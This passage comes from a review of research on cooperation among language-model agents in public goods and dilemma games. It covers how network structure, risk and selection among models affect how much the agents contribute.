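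The network experiments used small or older models, while newer ones were tested in games without a network. *CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark, found that recent models consistently defect in dilemmas played only once, which gives reason to doubt that the high cooperation of earlier models will carry over to newer ones.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, in groups of six. Players contributed to a common pot over ten rounds, and if the pot missed its target, they all risked losing their savings. Four of the models contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk, although they could only lose money by doing so. When five scripted partners contributed nothing and the target was out of reach, no model consistently contributed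 nothing, which was the best response. Cooperation among copies of one model can therefore come from a fixed tendency to contribute instead of a response to the other players.

The theory of network reciprocity requires successful strategies to spread, but if agents act from habit, a cluster of cooperators may earn more without anyone copying it. Some researchers have built the spread of successful strategies into their simulations. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 copies of GPT-4o followed written strategies that replicated and mutated over 100 generations. Scale-free networks sustained the most cooperation, while cooperation fluctuated wildly on stars and complete graphs. deCurto and deZarza (2026) assigned update rules from evolutionary game theory to as many as 80 agents and also found that the network affected cooperation.

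Without such selection, a network can spread defection instead. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small Qwen model play a public goods game, varying only who could see whose past choices. Groups earned most when agents saw none of the others' individual choices. With a fixed number of observation links, groups earned least when the links formed two communities joined by a bridge. Ilami and Heydari regard this as a reversal of network reciprocity, but their design left out two of its requirements. Agents never saw one another's payoffs, so they could not copy the more successful ones. The network also did not determine who benefited from a contribution, so cooperators could not direct their help to one another.

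People who run agents may create selection by replacing less profitable models with more profitable ones. Huynh and colleagues calculated the effect of such selection using pairwise comparison and the payoffs from groups that mixed two models. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least, because everyone in a group shares the same outcome and whoever gives less keeps more. In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share if the risk was moderate or high.
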